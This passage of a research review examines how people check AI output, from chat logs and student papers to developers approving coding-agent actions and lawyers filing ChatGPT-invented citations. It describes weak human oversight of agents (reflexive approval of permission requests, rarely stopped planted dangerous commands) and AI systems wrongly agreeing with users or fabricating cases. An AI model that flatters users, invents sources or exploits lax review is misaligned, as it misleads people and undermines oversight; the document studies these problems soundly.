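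Most of those checks would be missing from a chat record. But the interviews are poor evidence of how often people check, because the participants were mostly experienced users who volunteered to talk about it. "Something outside the conversation" also included a second AI system, which may repeat the first one's mistake.

Chat records are also more likely to reveal a check made outside the chat when it finds a problem. Suppose Ana asks a chatbot for a spreadsheet formula and tests it. If the formula fails, she pastes in the error message, and the record shows her disputing the answer. If it works, she asks her next question, and the record shows her accepting the answer, although she tested the formula in both cases.

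### How often users push back

In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) looked for doubt in a much larger set of conversations, drawn from the publicly shared chats in ShareChat and from WildChat, whose users had agreed to let researchers keep their ChatGPT conversations. A language model classified what users wrote immediately after each answer. In 368,644 cases, the user was responding to a checkable claim or recommendation. Users asked for support for the answer or disputed it in 28.7 percent of these cases and carried on without visible doubt in the rest.

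Biswas and Lin call the second response "accepting", but point out that it includes people who checked elsewhere. It is also the least accurate of the three labels, as a human reader agreed with 81 percent of a sample of "accepting" labels, compared with 89 percent for requests for support and 92 percent for disputes. If all the responses wrongly labelled "accepting" actually expressed doubt, the true share of acceptances would be around 40 percent.

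Asking a chatbot to support its answer is weaker evidence of critical engagement than disputing the answer. A user who asks "Are you sure?" is only sending the question back to the chatbot. Someone who writes "The notice says Monday" has compared the chatbot's answer with a notice, or at least with their memory of one.

Doubt was concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant replies, more than 70 percent of those replies expressed doubt. This group included about 14 percent of conversations that began with a request for technical help and 5.2 percent of those that began with a writing task. Technical users may be more careful, but they also find out sooner when an answer is wrong, because the program crashes, while a false sentence in a letter can go unnoticed.

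The wording of an answer only weakly predicted what the user did next. For example, users did not clearly request support less often after confident answers, and they disputed those answers slightly more often. If confident language made people less critical, we would expect fewer of both. This is only weak evidence against that idea, because the confident answers may have contained more mistakes.

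Pushing back is useful only if people do it when the AI is wrong. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) roughly tests this with 1,777 WildChat conversations in which a user stated a position and the chatbot clearly agreed or disagreed. One language model judged whether the chatbot was correct, and another labeled some of the cases as a check.

| What the chatbot did | Users pushed back when it was judged correct | Users pushed back when it was judged incorrect |
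|---|---|---|
| Disagreed with the user | 19.3% | 23.8% |
| Agreed with the user | 7.2% | 12.2% |

Users responded much more to whether the chatbot agreed with them than to whether it was right. They pushed back only about 5 percentage points more often when it made errors. The difference in the first row could easily be due to chance, and the one in the second row is borderline statistically significant.

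The second row is also weak evidence of carelessness. When a chatbot wrongly agrees with a user, the user made the mistake first and has no obvious reason to object. Researchers disagree on whether such cases count as overreliance.

The result in the first row depends heavily on which model decides what is correct. When a different model judged 144 of the disagreements, users pushed back on 13.8 percent of the correct ones and 26.6 percent of the incorrect ones, a gap of almost 13 points. Huang had not planned this analysis, and the software that detected pushback missed some short objections. The figures also leave out people who stopped replying, some of whom may have stopped because they no longer believed the chatbot.

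### What people keep

A chat record seldom shows what a user did with an answer unless the user comes back and mentions it. In *Who's in Charge?*, another study from Anthropic with outside collaborators, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found such cases in 1.5 million Claude conversations. Some users repeatedly asked for the exact words to send to a romantic partner, appeared to send them with little or no change, and returned for the next message. Others later regretted sending a message Claude had drafted, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

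These people had probably read the messages, so they better illustrate accepting text that did not express what they meant than accepting text unread. Such cases seem to be uncommon. Sharma and colleagues found a severe risk of distorting a person's beliefs, values or actions in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. That figure does not measure how often people copy text, because it would not include someone who pastes in a routine work email. Users also gave the riskier conversations higher approval than average, so a user's approval does not necessarily mean they were right to accept the answer.

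Researchers need the finished work as well as the chat to find out what people keep. Madsen Hardy, Fassihi and colleagues (2026) collected both at Boston University for *Generative AI Use in College Writing Classes*. Students in six introductory writing classes received ChatGPT subscriptions and lessons in using AI critically. They could use AI for up to half the text in a major assignment, as long as they put any text copied word for word from it in blue. After the semester, 50 of the 89 students shared a paper, and 34 shared a total of 44 chat logs.

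The logs contained 290 prompts. Students asked ChatGPT to write new text in 18.6 percent of them, to revise existing text in 24.5 percent, and to explain something in 23.8 percent. Most of the rest were requests for plans, sources or feedback. Students who asked for new text often did so only after a longer exchange.

The Boston students marked only 8.2 percent of the words in their papers in blue, as AI text. About half marked none, and among the others the share was 13.2 percent, still far below the limit. Jelson and colleagues, who logged every paste, also found that about half their students typed almost everything themselves. This makes it more plausible that the Boston students were honest about their copying, although the two groups had different assignments.

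However, students did not have to use blue text for the most common kind of help, in which ChatGPT revised a paragraph the student had written. A paper could therefore contain a good deal of ChatGPT's wording and no blue text.

Blue was meant to mark text that students had copied word for word. Madsen Hardy and colleagues found that whole paragraphs made up only 6.8 percent of the blue words, and they conclude that students had actively selected, revised and woven in the other passages. The students must have chosen which sentences to copy and where to put them, but the evidence of revision is weaker, because blue text was supposed to be unchanged. Nobody tested whether the passages were accurate or whether students had checked them.

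The students had also signed up for classes that encouraged experiments with AI, and the researchers were the instructors who would grade their papers. The students had more reason to be selective about ChatGPT's suggestions than someone writing a routine report, and those who relied on it most may have been least willing to share their work.

The study also compared students writing in a foreign language with the other students, but its figures for the two groups' prompts are inconsistent. Requests for revision made up 27 percent of the foreign-language writers' prompts, 13.1 percent of the other students' prompts, and 24.5 percent of all prompts. These shares are possible only if the foreign-language writers wrote about four-fifths of the prompts, but the figures for requests for explanations imply that they wrote only about a third.

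The researchers had both prompts and papers but did not match each student's chats to that student's paper, so we can't tell how much of ChatGPT's text the students threw away. A student who requested ten paragraphs and kept one good sentence would have as much blue text as one who requested a single sentence and pasted it in unread.

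## How software developers review and approve AI-written code

Unlike the Boston students, programmers routinely leave a record of how much AI output they keep. A code editor can log which suggestions a developer accepts. Version-control software stores every later change with its author and time, so researchers can see how much of the accepted code lasted and how soon somebody had to fix it. On GitHub, a site where developers share code, someone who wants to change a project opens a pull request. Others can comment on the proposed code, approve it or ask for changes before it is merged into the program.

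A developer who accepts AI-written code without reading it may still have checked it by running the project's tests. Those tests catch only the faults that somebody thought to test for, and if the AI also wrote the tests, they might repeat its mistakes about what the code should do.

*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites research by Rahman and Shihab, who found that developers later modify agent-written code less often than human-written code, but that a larger share of those modifications correct faults. A correction is evidence that a fault got past review, but it doesn't show whether the reviewer missed the fault or never looked at the code.

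### From single lines to the work of agents

Early assistants such as GitHub Copilot suggested a line or a function at a time, and researchers measured the share of suggestions that developers accepted. *Sea Change in Software Development* (2023) reported that Copilot users accepted more suggestions as they gained experience. Research cited in *AIDev* (2026) found that this acceptance rate varied markedly between users and over time, and that it was a better predictor of how productive developers felt than cruder measures of output. Like the rate in Gao's writing experiment, it does not reflect what people later change or delete.

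Developers now often give a coding agent a whole task. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's own agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. A Claude model listed the decisions in each session and judged who had made them. On average, people made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20 percent of the execution decisions, such as what code to write.

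For each instruction, the AI took about ten actions and produced about 2,400 words of output on average. Reading that much prose would take about ten minutes, and a typical session had about four instructions. Developers therefore have to choose whether to check each action, the finished code or only the result.

Leaving more to the agent is not necessarily careless. In sessions where the model rated the user an expert at the task, each instruction led to about 12 actions, compared with five for novices, and expert sessions succeeded more often. However, the model based its ratings partly on what users asked Claude to verify and whether they corrected it, so people who checked well were more likely to be rated experts in the first place.

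### More auto-approval and more interruptions

By default at the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action, but users could let it run without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, while people who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often while it worked, in around 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the work Claude does between one stop and the next.

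Anthropic thinks auto-approval rises because experienced users change how they supervise, from checking each step to monitoring the overall work and stepping in when something goes wrong. It could also rise because scrutiny fades. After hundreds of approvals without trouble, people may stop expecting problems, as complacent pilots do. The rise in interruptions favours Anthropic's explanation, since people who had stopped paying attention should interrupt less.

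A higher interruption rate among users who auto-approve may not mean that they step in more often, because a user who approves every step can also stop a bad one by refusing permission, which presumably doesn't count as an interruption. If a turn contains three requests and the user refuses 3 percent of requests, independently of one another, the user will refuse at least one request in about 9 percent of turns. If that user then switches to auto-approval and interrupts 9 percent of turns, they are stepping in no more often than before. To compare how often users intervene, researchers would need to count refusals and interruptions together.

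People also interrupt for reasons other than catching a mistake. When Claude sorted 500,000 interruptions by cause, in 32 percent the user supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17 percent Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 percent the user already had enough help to continue alone. Anthropic says experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. It also says some of the rise in auto-approval may come from people changing a default setting they never liked.

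The comparison may also partly reflect who becomes an experienced user, since heavy users may have favoured auto-approval from the start. It covers people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day.

Between August and December 2025, Anthropic staff went from intervening an average of 5.4 times per session to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. If the agent was making fewer mistakes, intervening less was reasonable. A stronger test of both explanations would compare how often people interrupt when the agent is going wrong with how often they interrupt when it isn't. If experienced users are monitoring well, the difference between those rates should be at least as large for them as for beginners who approve each step. The test would count refusing to approve a step as an interruption.

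### What a 97 percent approval rate can show

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission requests. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company says most requests are probably safe and routine, but infers from the high rate that many users approve them by reflex.

The approval rate alone cannot show whether developers weigh an AI's requests or approve them unread. Suppose 30 of 1,000 requests are dangerous. A perfect reviewer would refuse those 30 and approve the other 97 percent. Someone who refused 30 requests at random would have the same approval rate but would stop only about one of the dangerous ones. If fewer than 30 were dangerous, even a perfect reviewer would approve more than 97 percent.

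Anthropic contrasts this figure with the 39 percent of Claude's proposed plans that users reject. People may well read plans more closely, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with. A developer might reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach, but they have little reason to refuse a request to list the files in a folder.

A better comparison is between approval of harmless requests and approval of dangerous ones. Anthropic measured the latter by hiring 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor and replacing one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the test was about. They stopped the command in 143 sessions, or 13.6 percent. The rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

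Anthropic did not report how often the testers refused ordinary requests. If they refused 3 percent, as users do in everyday work, then they refused dangerous commands about 11 percentage points more often than ordinary requests overall, and 2 points more often after 50 requests, which is hardly better than refusing at random.

This is much stronger evidence of habitual approval than the 97 percent figure, but the testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where they would have lost nothing if a file was destroyed. Developers with their own projects at stake have more reason to read what they approve. The drop over a session could also be partly because people who approve requests quickly get through more of them, and so may make up more of those still there late in a session. Randomly choosing whether the dangerous command came early or late would rule this out.

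Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. It was announcing that an automatic filter, called auto mode, would replace most permission requests, and poor results for human reviewers would strengthen its case for the change. The filter blocked 89 percent of the same dangerous commands. That figure, too, needs to be compared with the share of harmless commands blocked, since a filter that blocked everything would score 100 percent. The company also says that auto mode lets Claude work longer without stopping and that business customers who use it produce about 25 percent more pull requests.

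Many users had already chosen not to review each action. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests, and as of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Shell commands can delete files or run programs. These users may still inspect the finished code.

### What happens to agent-written pull requests

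Reviewers see finished code in a pull request. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had opened in popular GitHub projects. Of these, 61.4 percent had no recorded review, about 23 percent were reviewed only by AI, and 15.9 percent had some human participation.

Duma and colleagues counted a pull request without comments as unreviewed, even if somebody had read the code and approved it silently. Their 84 percent also includes pull requests that nobody merged, so it isn't the share of code that developers merged unread. In a smaller sample, *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) found that projects merged 45 percent of agent-written pull requests reviewed only by AI tools, compared with 68 percent of those reviewed only by people.

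Human participation also depends on the project. In projects where Duma and colleagues could compare agent-written and human-written pull requests, people took part in about 30 percent of each kind. In the other projects, people took part in only about 10 percent of agent-written pull requests, an estimate based on their counts.

| In the same projects | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
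| Pull requests with any recorded review | 71.1% | 65.5% |
| Pull requests with human participation | 30.1% | 30.8% |
| Reviewed pull requests with human reviewers only | 8.1% | 25.2% |
| Human comments that gave an AI agent instructions | 25.9% | 1.6% |
| Other human review comments per 100 pull requests | 43 | 74 |

The last row, calculated from the researchers' counts, suggests that people discussed agent-written code less, though they took part about as often. But the row includes comments as minor as "thanks", while someone who tells an agent to fix a particular fault may have read the code carefully.

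*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that in mid-2025, over half of merged pull requests written by AI agents had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14 percent, close to the share for pull requests written by people.

In 40.1 percent of agent-written pull requests, the developer who started the agent was the only person who examined the code. The comparable figure for human-written code was 21.5 percent. Agarwal and colleagues found that agent-written code gets more independent review than human-written code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not. The developer should count when the question is whether anyone read the code, but whether they count as a second reader depends on how much they had already contributed to it.

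*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests in 2025, for a total of 11,429 reviews. The approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8 percent in the second. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the latest tenth. Approval of human-written code in the same projects did not rise, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

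Yu and colleagues think habituation best explains the pattern, because reviewers whose trust was justified would approve more code but inspect it just as closely. But they measured comments rather than inspection itself. If the agents improved, an equally careful reviewer would find fewer faults, write fewer comments and approve more code. They had no measure of code quality and acknowledge that they cannot rule out this explanation.

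Agarwal and colleagues see a conflict between this pattern and their own finding that review became more common. Both could be true, because a project can require a person to review every change while each reviewer looks less closely. The studies also cover different periods. Yu's data end in July 2025, about when the share of merged code without human review began to fall.

### Longer discussions and more complex code

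In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations about particular pieces of code in 300 projects. Human reviewers exchanged 11.8 percent more rounds of discussion over AI-generated code than over human-written code.

The 11.8 percent increase is small. Conversations about human-written code averaged 1.76 comments, so the increase brings the average to about 1.97, or one extra comment in every five conversations. That count includes replies from agents, which joined about two-thirds of these conversations and so wrote at least 0.66 of the 1.97 comments. In one 16-turn conversation, an agent offered to open a separate pull request and then explained that it couldn't, which lengthened the discussion without improving the review.

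These conversations exclude code that reviewers approved without comment, so the finding cannot show that people scrutinise AI-written code more overall. Questions aimed at understanding the code made up 17 percent of reviewers' opening comments on AI-generated code, compared with 31 percent on human-written code. Reviewers may have cared less about the reasoning behind AI-generated code, or expected an agent to explain it badly.

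Developers generally report demanding more evidence before they approve AI-written code, according to a survey in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026). The paper also describes an experiment in which Singh and colleagues tested whether such caution affects decisions. They asked 385 developers to accept or reject a code revision labelled as the work of a person or an AI. The label made no statistically clear difference, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. This fits the cost-benefit explanation, since complex code is harder to check.

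### Recordings of experienced developers

Pull requests don't record what developers did before submitting the code. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, observed this work in early 2025. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), its researchers had 16 developers complete 246 tasks in large projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly allowed or banned AI for each task, and most developers recorded their screens.

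The study provides three kinds of evidence about how the developers treated AI code:

| Source | Finding |
|---|---|
| Records from the code editor | Developers accepted less than 44 percent of what the AI generated |
| What developers reported | 75 percent read every line of AI code, and 56 percent often had to make major changes to it |
| Labelled screen recordings of 44 tasks with AI | Developers spent about 9 percent of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output |

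These developers gave AI code more thought before rejecting it than David gave his paragraph. They often reviewed, tested or modified the code first, and one lost at least an hour this way. They had good reason to be careful, because they knew the projects well and another developer usually reviewed their work against high standards.

The recordings don't confirm or refute the claim that developers read every line. In a two-hour task, 9 percent is about 11 minutes, enough to read roughly 2,600 words of prose. A developer could read every line of a short change in that time, but not of a long one. The developers estimated afterward that AI had cut the time their tasks took by 20 percent, but it had increased that time by 19 percent, so they may have misjudged how much they read as well.

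In February, METR (2026) reported on a larger experiment with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, but considered the results unreliable. Between 30 and 50 percent of developers said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. The raw figures suggest that AI now saves time, though the margins of error include the possibility of no effect. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked people how much AI increased the value of their work, but not how they checked it.

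Neither publication updates the figures on how much AI code developers accept, read or rewrite, so those figures describe tools that are now well over a year old. The February report does suggest one change in working habits. Some developers ran several agents at once, or worked on an unrelated task while an agent finished, which makes complacency more likely.

### Whether developers understand what they accept

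A developer can read code, test it and accept it correctly without learning how it works. In a randomised experiment, Shen and Tamkin of Anthropic asked 52 software developers to complete a task using a programming library that was new to them, some with AI and some without. All of them then took a quiz without AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that those who had used AI scored 17 percent lower and had not finished the task significantly faster.

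Developers who worked without AI scored an average of 0.738 standard deviations higher than those who used it. If scores in both groups followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen developer from the first group would have about a 70 percent chance of outscoring one from the second.

Quiz scores also varied with how each participant used the AI, which Shen and Tamkin classified from screen recordings. Developers who engaged with the material while using AI tended to still learn from the task, while those who handed the work over did not. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) adds that participants who delegated to the AI had the lowest scores.

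The experiment randomly assigned participants to work with or without AI, but those with AI chose how to use it. The overall gap is therefore good evidence that using AI reduced learning, but the differences between styles of use are weaker evidence that delegating to AI caused the reduction.

Contractor and Reyes found a similar split among students writing essays, but the opposite overall effect. Access to AI raised the students' unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, mainly because of those who had asked it to explain the topic. AI's effect on learning therefore seems to depend on the task and on what people ask it for.

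Poor understanding can also make developers less effective at reviewing later code. A developer who delegates their first task with a library may have to review the agent's next piece of code without knowing what correct code looks like. Shen and Tamkin's quiz measured knowledge of the library but not how well people reviewed new code, so their experiment does not show how many more errors such a developer would miss.

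## What workers say about their own checking

Many developers leave a public record of their work, but nurses and salespeople generally don't. Researchers can survey all three groups about whether they check AI output, and why. But respondents report what they believe they do, or are willing to admit, which may differ from what they actually do.

### Confidence in the AI and in oneself

For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. They asked each person for three examples of how they had used it and kept 936. In one, a nurse had ChatGPT write a pamphlet for newly diagnosed diabetics, then compared the pamphlet with her hospital's guidelines.

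For each example, participants said whether they had done any critical thinking and explained their answer. They also rated whether six mental activities, such as recalling facts and evaluating quality, took more or less effort with AI than without it. The activities come from Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of learning goals that many teachers use.

Participants reported thinking critically in 59 percent of the examples. This covers more than critical engagement, because some people counted writing a careful prompt or adjusting the tone of an email. In their written comments, 114 of the 319 participants described comparing the output with outside sources or their own expertise. Others may have done so without mentioning it.

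The 59 percent figure also doesn't mean that people think critically about that share of what AI gives them. Participants picked their own examples, and someone who used AI 50 times a day supplied as many as someone who used it once a week. They had also just read examples of critical thinking, such as verifying code, which helped them understand the question but may have hinted at the expected answer.

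Participants rated their confidence on a scale from 1 to 5. Each extra point of confidence that the AI could do the task roughly halved the odds of a yes (coefficient −0.69). Each extra point of confidence in their own ability to do the task raised the odds by about 30 percent (0.26), and each extra point of confidence in their ability to evaluate the output raised them by about 36 percent (0.31). If a task had a 59 percent chance of a yes, one more point of confidence in the AI would lower that to about 42 percent, while one more point of self-confidence would raise it to about 65 percent.

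The cost-benefit explanation predicts this pattern. People who trust the AI with a task expect fewer errors, so checking seems less worthwhile to them, while people who know the task well expect to catch more errors, so checking seems more worthwhile. But the same people reported their confidence and their thinking in one sitting, so checking may also have affected their confidence. Someone who checks and finds mistakes will lose confidence in the AI, and someone who didn't check may justify it by saying that the AI is good at the task. Lee and colleagues state that their analysis does not establish causation. They also did not measure how well the AI had done each task, so some of the confident people may have been right to skip the check.

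### From doing a task to overseeing it

Most participants said that AI made thinking easier. These shares, calculated from the published counts, leave out cases where the activity was irrelevant to the task:

| Activity | Less effort with AI | About the same | More effort with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 72% | 24% | 4% |
| Organising and summarising ideas | 79% | 16% | 5% |
| Applying knowledge to a problem | 69% | 26% | 5% |
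| Breaking a problem down | 72% | 24% | 4% |
| Putting ideas together | 76% | 19% | 5% |
| Evaluating quality | 55% | 29% | 16% |

Lee and colleagues conclude from the written comments that workers' effort shifts from gathering information to verifying it, from solving problems to fitting the AI's answer into their work, and from carrying out tasks to overseeing them. A lawyer who used ChatGPT to find relevant laws, for example, said that verifying its answers took valuable time because AI tends to make things up. Lee and colleagues call the overseeing role "stewardship" because the person remains accountable for work the AI produced.

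The ratings support a more modest version of this claim. Evaluation was the activity most likely to take more effort with AI, but workers still rated it as taking less effort more than half the time. For most of them, oversight seems to have become a larger share of a smaller total effort.

### Why the survey doesn't show a decline in skill

Lee and colleagues surveyed only regular AI users, and only once, so they could not compare people with their earlier selves or with people who don't use AI. They asked about effort and did not test anyone's ability to think. Fortune (2025) still reported the study as finding that relying too much on tools such as ChatGPT is associated with weaker critical thinking, and other readers have gone further, taking it as proof that AI erodes the skill.

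The effort people report is a poor measure of their skill. Lee and colleagues point out that people who report less effort may be thinking just as much with better support, handing the thinking to the AI, or thinking less. They may also mistake an easier task for less critical thinking, as some participants did, often when they were happy with the AI's answer.

The paper's wording makes the misreading easier. Its introduction includes a warning that automation can leave people's judgement "atrophied and unprepared", but this summarises Bainbridge's 1983 argument. The conclusion also mentions possible skill loss, which the survey did not measure. Evidence of skill loss has to come from tests, like the quiz Shen and Tamkin gave developers.

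Anthropic (2026) surveyed Claude users for its June Economic Index report, and 68 percent said they learned more with AI. Users who handed whole tasks to AI said this about as often as everyone else. Anthropic acknowledges that skills could erode even in people who report learning more.

### Careful with code, less careful with actions

In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues asked 203 developers in August and September 2026 how they supervise coding agents. To review an agent's code, 63 percent said they compared it with the requirements, 56 percent inspected the diff (a display of the lines that changed), and 38 percent relied on automated tests. These percentages count the developers who use each method and don't measure how much of the code they check.

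Of the 202 who answered, 69 percent agreed that line-by-line review cannot keep up with the code that agents produce. Yet 52 percent said they carefully reviewed most or all of it, so at least a fifth must have said both. They may read the important parts closely and skim the rest, or they may now count a less thorough review as careful. Half of all respondents said they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

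An AI agent may take actions that leave no trace in the code, such as deleting files or connecting to the internet. Wu and colleagues asked developers how often they approved seven types of action without close review. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all code, 61 percent said they often approved at least one type without close review, compared with 67 percent of the others.

This suggests that care with code doesn't necessarily carry over to actions, but the groups were small. Given the margin of error on the 6-point gap, careful reviewers could be anywhere from about 19 points less likely to wave something through to about 7 points more likely. Waving through at least one of seven types of action is also a low bar. No single type exceeded 36 percent, and reading passwords and other sensitive files was the lowest at 21 percent. However, developers who inspected diffs reported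 closer review of four types of action, including destructive commands, so some careful habits may carry over.

Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent said they often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of other developers. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. They treat these approvals as a habit rather than a mistake, because a familiar or harmless action may need no scrutiny. Logged approval rates also can't show whether an approval was a mistake, but they record what people clicked.

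The researchers kept only 203 of 583 submissions. They dropped 251 because people had finished too quickly, and five because the respondent identified itself as a bot or language model. An answer in one rejected submission began "A strong survey response would be:", so someone had probably pasted in a chatbot's reply without reading it. The screening was necessary, but it may also have removed real developers who rush through both surveys and permission requests.

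### What people can and cannot report

Surveys are a good way to learn why workers don't check AI output. A sales representative in Lee's study had a daily quota to meet and so did not "have much room to ponder over the result". A marketing writer left verification to colleagues whose job it was. Both would look careless in a log, but they would need different remedies, and the second may not need one. Others wanted to check but did not know the subject well enough.

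Only 7 percent of developers in Wu's survey said they reviewed pull requests with a lot of AI-written code in roughly the same way as other pull requests. Although 83 percent said agents had reduced their workload, 59 percent found it very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they had not written.

It is harder to establish whether the checking took place. Ana will remember the day she changed 12 percent to 11 percent, because she found a mistake. She is less likely to remember the paragraphs she approved unchanged. If memory works this way, people will overestimate how often they check and how often they find mistakes when they do. Wu and colleagues asked about the past month to limit such errors, but a worker may approve hundreds of suggestions in a month.

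People may also exaggerate their checking to look conscientious. In *Introducing Anthropic Interviewer*, Anthropic (2025) reports that 69 percent of 1,000 professionals mentioned a stigma around using AI at work. One fact-checker among them told no one about their process. Anonymity helps, but people can also believe they check more carefully than they do.

In the same interviews, 65 percent of professionals said they mainly used AI to work with them rather than to do tasks for them. In Anthropic's records of Claude conversations, 47 percent of tasks fitted that description. The professionals may have overstated how much they work with AI, but the records covered different people and counted tasks, so heavy users carried more weight. People may also rework Claude's output after the chat ends, which the records would not show.

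A similar gap appears between how many students say they check AI output and how often people click on its sources. In *Understanding Student Use of Large Language Models Across Computer Science Subfields* (2026), at least 93 percent of the students who used AI on an assignment said they had verified its output in some way. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) found that people clicked on ChatGPT's references only about 12 percent of the time, and less often in other systems. The students could run their code, and they could also count "manual reasoning" as verification, which might mean reading the answer and finding it sensible. So even if the students answered truthfully, the results may differ because the tasks and the definitions of checking did.

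People can give misleading answers to even simple questions about using AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked one group whether they would rather do each of several simple tasks alone or with AI, and they chose AI for 33 percent of the tasks. A second group, who had a chatbot available while they did the tasks, used it for 47 percent. The first group stated preferences rather than predictions, and the second may have used the chatbot more because researchers provided it. Even so, people who answer a survey question are in much the same position as the first group.

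Even honest people cannot report influence they did not notice. The writers who felt in control of their essays would have said in a survey that they judged every suggestion for themselves. If an AI summary leaves out a warning and the manager never learns of it, the manager cannot report having missed it.

### Matching each answer with a record of the same task

A better survey would ask workers about one piece of work soon after they finish it and compare their answers with a log of what they did. When Ana sends a report, the software could show her one AI paragraph and ask what, if anything, she checked it against. "I didn't read it" would be an ordinary option, and her manager would not see her answer. The log would have to cover other programs too, since she would check the paragraph against the register.

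Suppose researchers did this for 100 paragraphs, with these invented results:

| | Log shows the register open | Log does not |
|---|---|---|
| Writer says they opened the register | 35 | 25 |
| Writer says they did not | 5 | 35 |

A survey alone would put the rate of checking at 60 percent, and a log alone would put it at 40 percent. Comparing the two shows that 25 of every 60 reported checks are missing from the log. The survey question has to be about opening the register, because checking a suggestion against memory also leaves no trace in the log.

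The researchers could test whether the checks worked by planting errors in some paragraphs and having the software correct them before the report went out. They should also leave some writers unquestioned, because being asked may make people more careful next time. If the questioned writers began opening the register more often than the others, the survey would be changing how often writers check.

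In *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education*, Pitts, Rani and colleagues (2025) gave 50 students 14 programming problems with AI advice, which was deliberately wrong on six of them, and then asked the students how far they had relied on it. Students who rated themselves as more overreliant had followed more of the wrong advice, but the correlation was only 0.355, so the ratings accounted for about 13 percent of the variation. The students answered minutes after the task, when their memory should have been at its best. Part of the mismatch arises because the questionnaire asked about habits such as accepting suggestions without understanding them, which a student who had studied a wrong suggestion and believed it would truthfully deny.

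For *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, Hugie, Hatscher and colleagues (2026) recorded ten biologists using an AI agent to analyse their own tissue images. Afterward, the biologists rated how much they had relied on images, plots, explanations, code and an automatic reviewer. As a group, they knew what they had looked at, since their ratings put the five in the same order as the recordings did, with images first.

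The workers were less reliable guides to how closely they had looked. Asked about ten stages of analysis, including some that not all of them reached, they called inspection essential in 75 of 100 ratings, but just over half of the 201 inspections in the recordings were brief glances. One biologist later named unusually large cells as a reason to doubt a result, but had seen large cells during the session and attributed them to the tissue. The agent had caused them by choosing an unsuitable method. A questionnaire alone would have captured the biologist's sound rule for catching errors but not the failure to apply it. Four of the ten workers also inspected data or results in a separate image viewer, so the agent's log would have missed some of their most careful work.

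Liu and colleagues collected all three kinds of evidence by planting errors, recording browser logs and asking participants about their strategies in a questionnaire. But participants described their strategies only after finishing every task, and the researchers used the answers to support their interpretation of the logs rather than using the logs to test the answers.

Survey answers can be matched to people's AI sessions on a large scale. For its June 2026 report, Anthropic linked the answers of about 9,700 people to up to 20 of each person's sessions. It matched answers to people rather than to particular tasks, and it asked about jobs and learning, not checking.

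## Fabricated citations and other errors that reached courts and clients

A lawyer who files a brief with invented cases may have to tell a judge, sometimes under oath, who wrote it, who read it and who looked up the citations. The resulting court orders show in unusual detail how an office handled AI text before filing it, whereas people who answer surveys rarely have to prove that they checked anything.

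An invented citation also works much like a planted error. Language models sometimes "hallucinate", or produce false material that looks genuine, and a hallucinated case can have a plausible name, court and page number. But looking up a case takes little time and should nearly always expose a fake. If one reaches a judge, either nobody looked it up or somebody did and filed it anyway.

### Mata v. Avianca

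The first high-profile case in the US federal courts involved an airline passenger, Roberto Mata, who said a metal serving cart had hit his knee. The airline, Avianca, argued that he had sued too late. One of his lawyers, Steven Schwartz, needed court decisions showing that a bankruptcy had paused the time limit for suing. His firm's research service had limited access to federal cases, so he used ChatGPT for the first time.

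According to Castel's (2023) sanctions order in *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.*, Schwartz first asked ChatGPT to argue his side and then asked it for supporting cases, with prompts such as "show me more cases". Six of the decisions it supplied did not exist. Schwartz could not appear in that court, so Peter LoDuca, a colleague of more than 25 years, signed the brief. LoDuca reviewed it for style and grammar but did not look up any of the cases.

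Schwartz checked some of ChatGPT's cases in the research service. He confirmed two but couldn't find one called *Varghese*. His testimony seems to place this search before he filed the brief, although Castel notes that Schwartz may have meant a later submission. When Avianca's lawyers reported that they couldn't find most of the cases either, Schwartz, by his own account, thought the cases might be unpublished or hard to get.

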